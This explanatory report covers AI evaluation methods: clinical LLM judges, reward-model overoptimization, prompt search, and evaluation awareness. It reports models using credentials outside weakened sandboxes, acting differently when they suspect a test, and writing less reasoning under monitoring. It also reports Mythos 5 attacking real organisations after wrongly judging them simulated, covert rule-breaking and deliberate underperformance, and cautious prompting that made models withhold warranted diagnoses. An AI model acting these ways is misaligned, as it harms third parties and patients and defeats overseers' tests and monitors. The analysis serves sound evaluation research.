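An answer can also score well by not committing to a diagnosis or treatment. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four AI models on 300 clinical questions each, with and without a cautious prompt. The prompt instructed the models to list the evidence they had and lacked, and not to give a firm diagnosis or treatment without enough information. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged answers for unsafe overconfidence, such as a firm diagnosis based on too little evidence. It flagged 49.3% of answers without the cautious prompt and 24.7% with it.

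A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers and found an improvement of 13.1 points, about half the first judge's figure. Two physicians reviewed a sample of answers that only the first judge had called unsafe, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could assess. In another sample, the first judge flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. Its weakness was therefore false alarms, whereas the scribe judges had low sensitivity.

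The larger problem was that the score counted a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the case contained enough information. On 330 such cases, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those four drops average 19 points, compared with 30 overall, so Gemini probably supplied more than a quarter of the cases. A single AI judge graded the diagnoses and no clinician checked the grades, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain Gemini's fall from 75% to 17%.

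The models did become more cautious. When Afrasyab kept the prompt's headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the overconfidence rate rose to nearly 80%, so the judge wasn't just rewarding the format. The tradeoff looks worthwhile for GPT-5.5, but a team choosing by the safety score would have adopted the prompt for Gemini too. Composer's reward similarly favoured asking questions over making risky edits.

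### The curve of true quality

In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how true quality changes as a system is pushed towards a higher score. Paying people to rate so many answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences and optimised against those. At every stage they could compare the smaller model's score with the large model's "true" score.

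They tried two methods. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gain in true quality followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. α determines the early improvement and β the harm from over-optimisation. Both depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models.

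The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, with quality measured in standard deviations of the true score:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The selected answer's true quality peaks when it is chosen from 147 answers. With more answers to choose from, its score keeps rising but its true quality falls. For reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 7.4 if α is three times β. That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it moves the model much further for the same improvement.

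The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Results on individual questions were less regular. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the system chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, a description of a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. The "true" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, rated the pothole above the sponge, so it was a flawed proxy too.

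Later work broadly confirms the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate overoptimization in these methods either.

The 2022 study couldn't say exactly how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a limit:

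gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Only more data can, and it does so slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape fitted the results closely. The formula limits how much quality can improve but doesn't predict how far it will fall once improvement stops.

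A team can add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping early. The result was similar in the medical study, where a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but left coverage less than two points above the untrained model's.

### Choosing prompts without training

A hospital that never retrains its AI scribe can still over-optimise for the judge's scores by trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores highest. More data makes each prompt's score less subject to chance but doesn't remove the judge's bias, as with ChatGPT's approval ratings. If the judge can't detect omissions and gives higher scores to polished writing, the search will favour prompts that produce polished notes, regardless of what those notes leave out. Programs can now write and test prompts automatically, and Abou Mrad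 and colleagues say this can match the gains from retraining.

Fox and colleagues used one of these programs to improve the prompt of their fact-by-fact omission checker. The program learned from 45 consultations and used 20 others to decide which new prompts to keep. The winning prompt gained 5.2 points on those 20, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 consultations that the program had not used. Luck could explain the apparent gain, which came from eight wins and three losses. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

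The 47 consultations revealed the false gain because the researchers knew which facts they had removed. If the same judge, which couldn't detect omissions, had graded the final test, its scores could have shown an improvement that didn't exist.

### Tests outside the judge's influence

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one on a sealed set of cases that nobody used during development. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the version, and they shouldn't know which version wrote each note or how the judge scored it. Blinding matters because experts defer to machines. In one mammography study, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

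Human assessors can also be unreliable. Three urologists who reviewed 124 consultations showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings from a set of 90 answers because they looked templated. The physician had called 88% of the answers unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier set. A test therefore needs several assessors and a rule, set in advance, for handling disagreements. The assessors should also work from the transcript or recording, not from a doctor's note. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript.

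A sealed test set becomes less reliable with reuse because developers revise failed versions in response to the results, which partly fits the next version to the test. Replacing the cases stops developers from fitting the system to particular notes, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that some version passes by luck. Suppose a version no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing. If the team submits ten such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The team could limit the number of attempts, require stronger evidence after each failure, or keep a final set that it uses only once.

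After release, clinicians should also review a random sample of the notes that the judge passed. Suppose a scribe writes 10,000 notes a week, 2% of them lack an important instruction, and the hospital uses the scoring judge described above. The judge would flag about 654 notes, but only 17 of those would have the omission, and it would pass the other 183 notes that have it. A random sample of 300 passed notes would contain about six of them, enough to show that the judge was missing most of the omissions.

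Random review is still slow to detect small changes. If the omission rate doubled to 4%, the weekly count would rise from about six to twelve, which a team should notice within a few weeks. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 notes from before the change and as many from after it, by the formula used earlier for Claude's serving faults. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge.

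The hospital should set a rollback rule in advance, specifying which clinical results will make it restore the old version even if the judge's scores have improved. It can't apply the rule until those results arrive, and outcomes such as hospital admissions may take months, as they did at the VA. If the judge blocks unsafe notes or sends urgent cases to a clinician, switching it off could remove a safeguard, so the hospital should test the fallback first.

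These precautions take clinicians' time, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals are untested. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the others had a median of three. None of the 49 tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time. Only three used the judge's scores for training, but the review didn't count teams that informally keep whichever prompt scores best.

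The FDA's guidance on planned updates to AI devices calls for justified reference standards and test data kept separate from development, but it sets no accuracy threshold for AI judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper says that AI adjudicators should be independent, as human adjudicators should be. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when it has used a judge's scores to choose the update.

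## Safety test results when models recognise the test

The strongest general-purpose models can often recognise a safety test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave better when they do. So when a newer model misbehaves less in a test, it may have improved, or it may just have recognised the test.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and networks an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that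 it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### What the sandbox test counts

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether models will leave a sandbox. Each scenario sets a routine task in a flawed sandbox and leaves something outside it that would help finish the task, such as a password. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios (Yang Liang, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one, so nothing real is at risk.

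Anthropic counts three things: reaching or trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Pogorelec's figures appear to be the second count. Opus 5.5, its sister models and Mythos 5.2 still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their misaligned use was below 2%, so a headline writer could quote either number for the same model.

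The last column below comes from a separate Anthropic audit with different scenarios.

| Model | Used outside resources | Misaligned use | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% | |
| Mythos 5.1 | | 12.7% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 43% |

The fall from 39% to about 3% is too large to be due to chance. If each model ran 1,700 scenarios once, the standard error of the difference between the two newest models would be about 0.6 points, so the drop from 3.3% to 3.1% could easily be due to chance.

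### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, appeared on 2 December 2026. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

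AISI used different scenarios from Anthropic's sandbox test, so the 96% and 3.1% figures can't be combined. AISI also counted every run in which the possibility of being tested came up, including runs where the model dismissed it or behaved as it would have anyway.

The audit in the table uses a stricter standard. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

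Counting only what a model writes down is simpler but less reliable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down. The written count can also rise for reasons other than greater suspicion. Mythos Preview voiced about 30% more suspicion than Opus 4.6, but hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, attributes this mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. The count can also fall because a model writes less, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

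### The average of two rates

Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. If m₁ is its misbehaviour rate in those runs and m₀ its rate in the others, then:

observed rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀

Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 runs, finds suspicion in 960 of them and sees no misbehaviour at all. When an event never happens in n independent runs, the upper 95% bound on its rate is roughly 3/n. For all 1,000 runs that is 0.3%, which sounds excellent. But only 40 runs show how the model behaves without suspicion, and for those the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/40), gives 7.2%.)

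A model that misbehaved in 7.5% of the runs where it didn't suspect a test, and never in the others, would misbehave in an average of three runs per 1,000. To lower the bound on m₀ to 0.3%, the developer would need 1,000 runs without suspicion, or 25,000 in total if the model still suspected a test in 96% of them. If the model did suspect a test in half of the 40 runs counted as free of suspicion, only 20 useful runs would be left and the bound would double to 15%.

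The 40 runs probably aren't typical either. A model is less likely to suspect a test when the task is mundane and the temptation to misbehave is mild, so good behaviour in those runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves in harder cases. Hospitals have the same problem when they judge a risk score using only patients who weren't treated. Both problems can be addressed by experiment, which for models means deliberately changing how much they suspect a test and measuring how their behaviour changes.

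### Experiments that change suspicion

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Training the models to reason about written safety principles cut OpenAI o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an alignment evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Some of the fall could therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

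Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. It is hard to know whether a steered model is showing its natural behaviour, because usually nobody knows what that behaviour is. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by training a model to add type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, more often when it appeared to be under evaluation. With the right steering pattern, the model wrote code as it did in deployment even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is good evidence that steering can work, but it doesn't establish that steering works equally well when the difference is more complicated than a coding habit, or when a developer doesn't know what to look for.

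Anthropic tried a similar intervention on Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to akulakov, suppressing the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness made the model slightly but consistently more likely to cooperate with misuse and to deceive. Suppressing these patterns can also disrupt other things, so some of the rise in bad behaviour might come from the model working less well in general. Adding random patterns of the same strength tests for this. If they cause the same rise, reduced evaluation awareness isn't the explanation.

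A company could publish such a comparison with each release. By the formula used for the Claude serving faults, detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs with normal suspicion and another 2,300 with suspicion suppressed. Running each of Siren's scenarios twice under each condition would be more than enough, if repeated runs of a scenario were independent.

### When the model wrongly thinks it is in a simulation

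Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

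*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things.

This complicates the formula, since m₁ can be higher than m₀. It also makes written suspicion a doubtful way to sort runs. If a model says "this is only a simulation" while doing what it would have done anyway, the remark excuses the behaviour but didn't cause it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a model has no fault, because the model may have behaved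 well only because it noticed the test.

### Did Claude improve?

Anthropic hasn't fully worked out why its newer models did better in the sandbox. Yang Liang reports that the company's researchers think training examples and practice environments that taught the models to respect boundaries may have helped.

Two findings suggest that much of the improvement is real. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, misaligned use fell from 12.7% to at most 1.6%, while the audit's measure of test awareness rose only from 35% to 36%. If suspicion in the sandbox also rose from 35% to 36%, and the models never misbehaved when suspicious, the increase would have lowered the rate of misaligned use only to about 12.5%. The newer models also kept reaching outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios, which would be odd if they were behaving well because they suspected a test, unless they treated looking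 around as harmless.

Test recognition could explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% only under fairly extreme conditions. If Mythos 5.2 would still use outside resources at least 39% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, it would have to suspect one in at least 92% of the sandbox scenarios and never use outside resources in those. The actual rate of suspicion in these scenarios is missing. AISI's 96% can't replace it, but suggests that such a high rate shouldn't be ruled out without measuring it.

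However, two models can recognise a test equally often and still respond to it differently. If the practice environments looked like Siren, training may have taught the newer models what to do in that type of scenario without changing their behaviour much elsewhere. Anthropic now runs Siren on each new model before deployment and uses the results to decide what to fix, so Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect the Siren score to improve faster than behaviour in general.

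Both things probably happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk as "low", and the sandbox results are consistent with that rating. They don't show that Mythos 5.2 is twelve times safer than Mythos 5 in ordinary use, and Anthropic cautions against reading Siren's rates as real-world probabilities.

Test recognition may also explain part of the improvement from Anthropic's remedies. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described it and its limits and told them to stop and report missing permissions. Clear rules should help an agent that doesn't know what it may touch, but they may also make the scenario look more like a test. Anthropic could separate the two effects by checking whether models suspect a test more often when it adds the instructions.

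### More realistic tests

A model has no special reason to behave differently in a test if it can't distinguish the test from ordinary work. AISI's researchers have tried to measure how close their tests are to this standard. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They also examined whether the models tended to distinguish tests from deployment and, separately, whether they could.

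Whether a model can recognise tests is a stricter standard than how often it says it suspects one. A researcher could mix 500 test transcripts with 500 real ones, ask the model how likely each is to be a test, and calculate the AUC. If the AUC were 0.9, a low count of voiced suspicion would give little reassurance, because the model could usually tell tests from real use.

Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real sessions, where users have allowed it, and letting the new model take over partway through, so that everything before that point is authentic. But as soon as the new model does something the old one didn't, someone has to invent the file or web page that comes back, and mistakes there can reveal the test. Ordinary sessions also seldom tempt the model to misbehave. Adding a temptation, such as an exposed password, makes the test more informative but less believable.

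Making a test more realistic can also make it less safe. The surest way to make an internet connection look real is to provide one, but this can let the model act outside the test, as the hacking exercise showed. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems.

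### Counting misbehaviour in real use

Records of actual use don't require anyone to build a convincing test, though a model may still suspect that real work is a test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The model took these actions to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

Most completions offer no opportunity to misbehave, so a rate this low can't be compared directly with the sandbox figures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of all completions and only one in 1,000 contains the kind of temptation Siren sets up. It then misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it could. To compare real use with a test, a company has to count the opportunities to misbehave as well as the misbehaviour.

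The monitor's errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. In a million completions with 100 real cases, a monitor that correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,080 flags, of which only 7% are genuine. A plot of the company's flags would therefore show mostly false positives. People need to review at least a sample of the flags to correct the rate and, as with the scribe's notes, a sample of the completions the monitor passed.

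It is easy to underestimate how many incidents a search misses. Anthropic's first search for incidents like the four above covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth because its transcripts were not among them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This second search found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a weak check on a search, because a method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

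If review is accurate, data from real use can show changes between releases that are too small for a test of 1,700 scenarios to detect. Detecting a rate that doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 235,000 completions from each version, which a popular service handles in hours. The company should run both versions side by side, as in a staged rollout, so the comparison can begin only once some customers are already using the new model.
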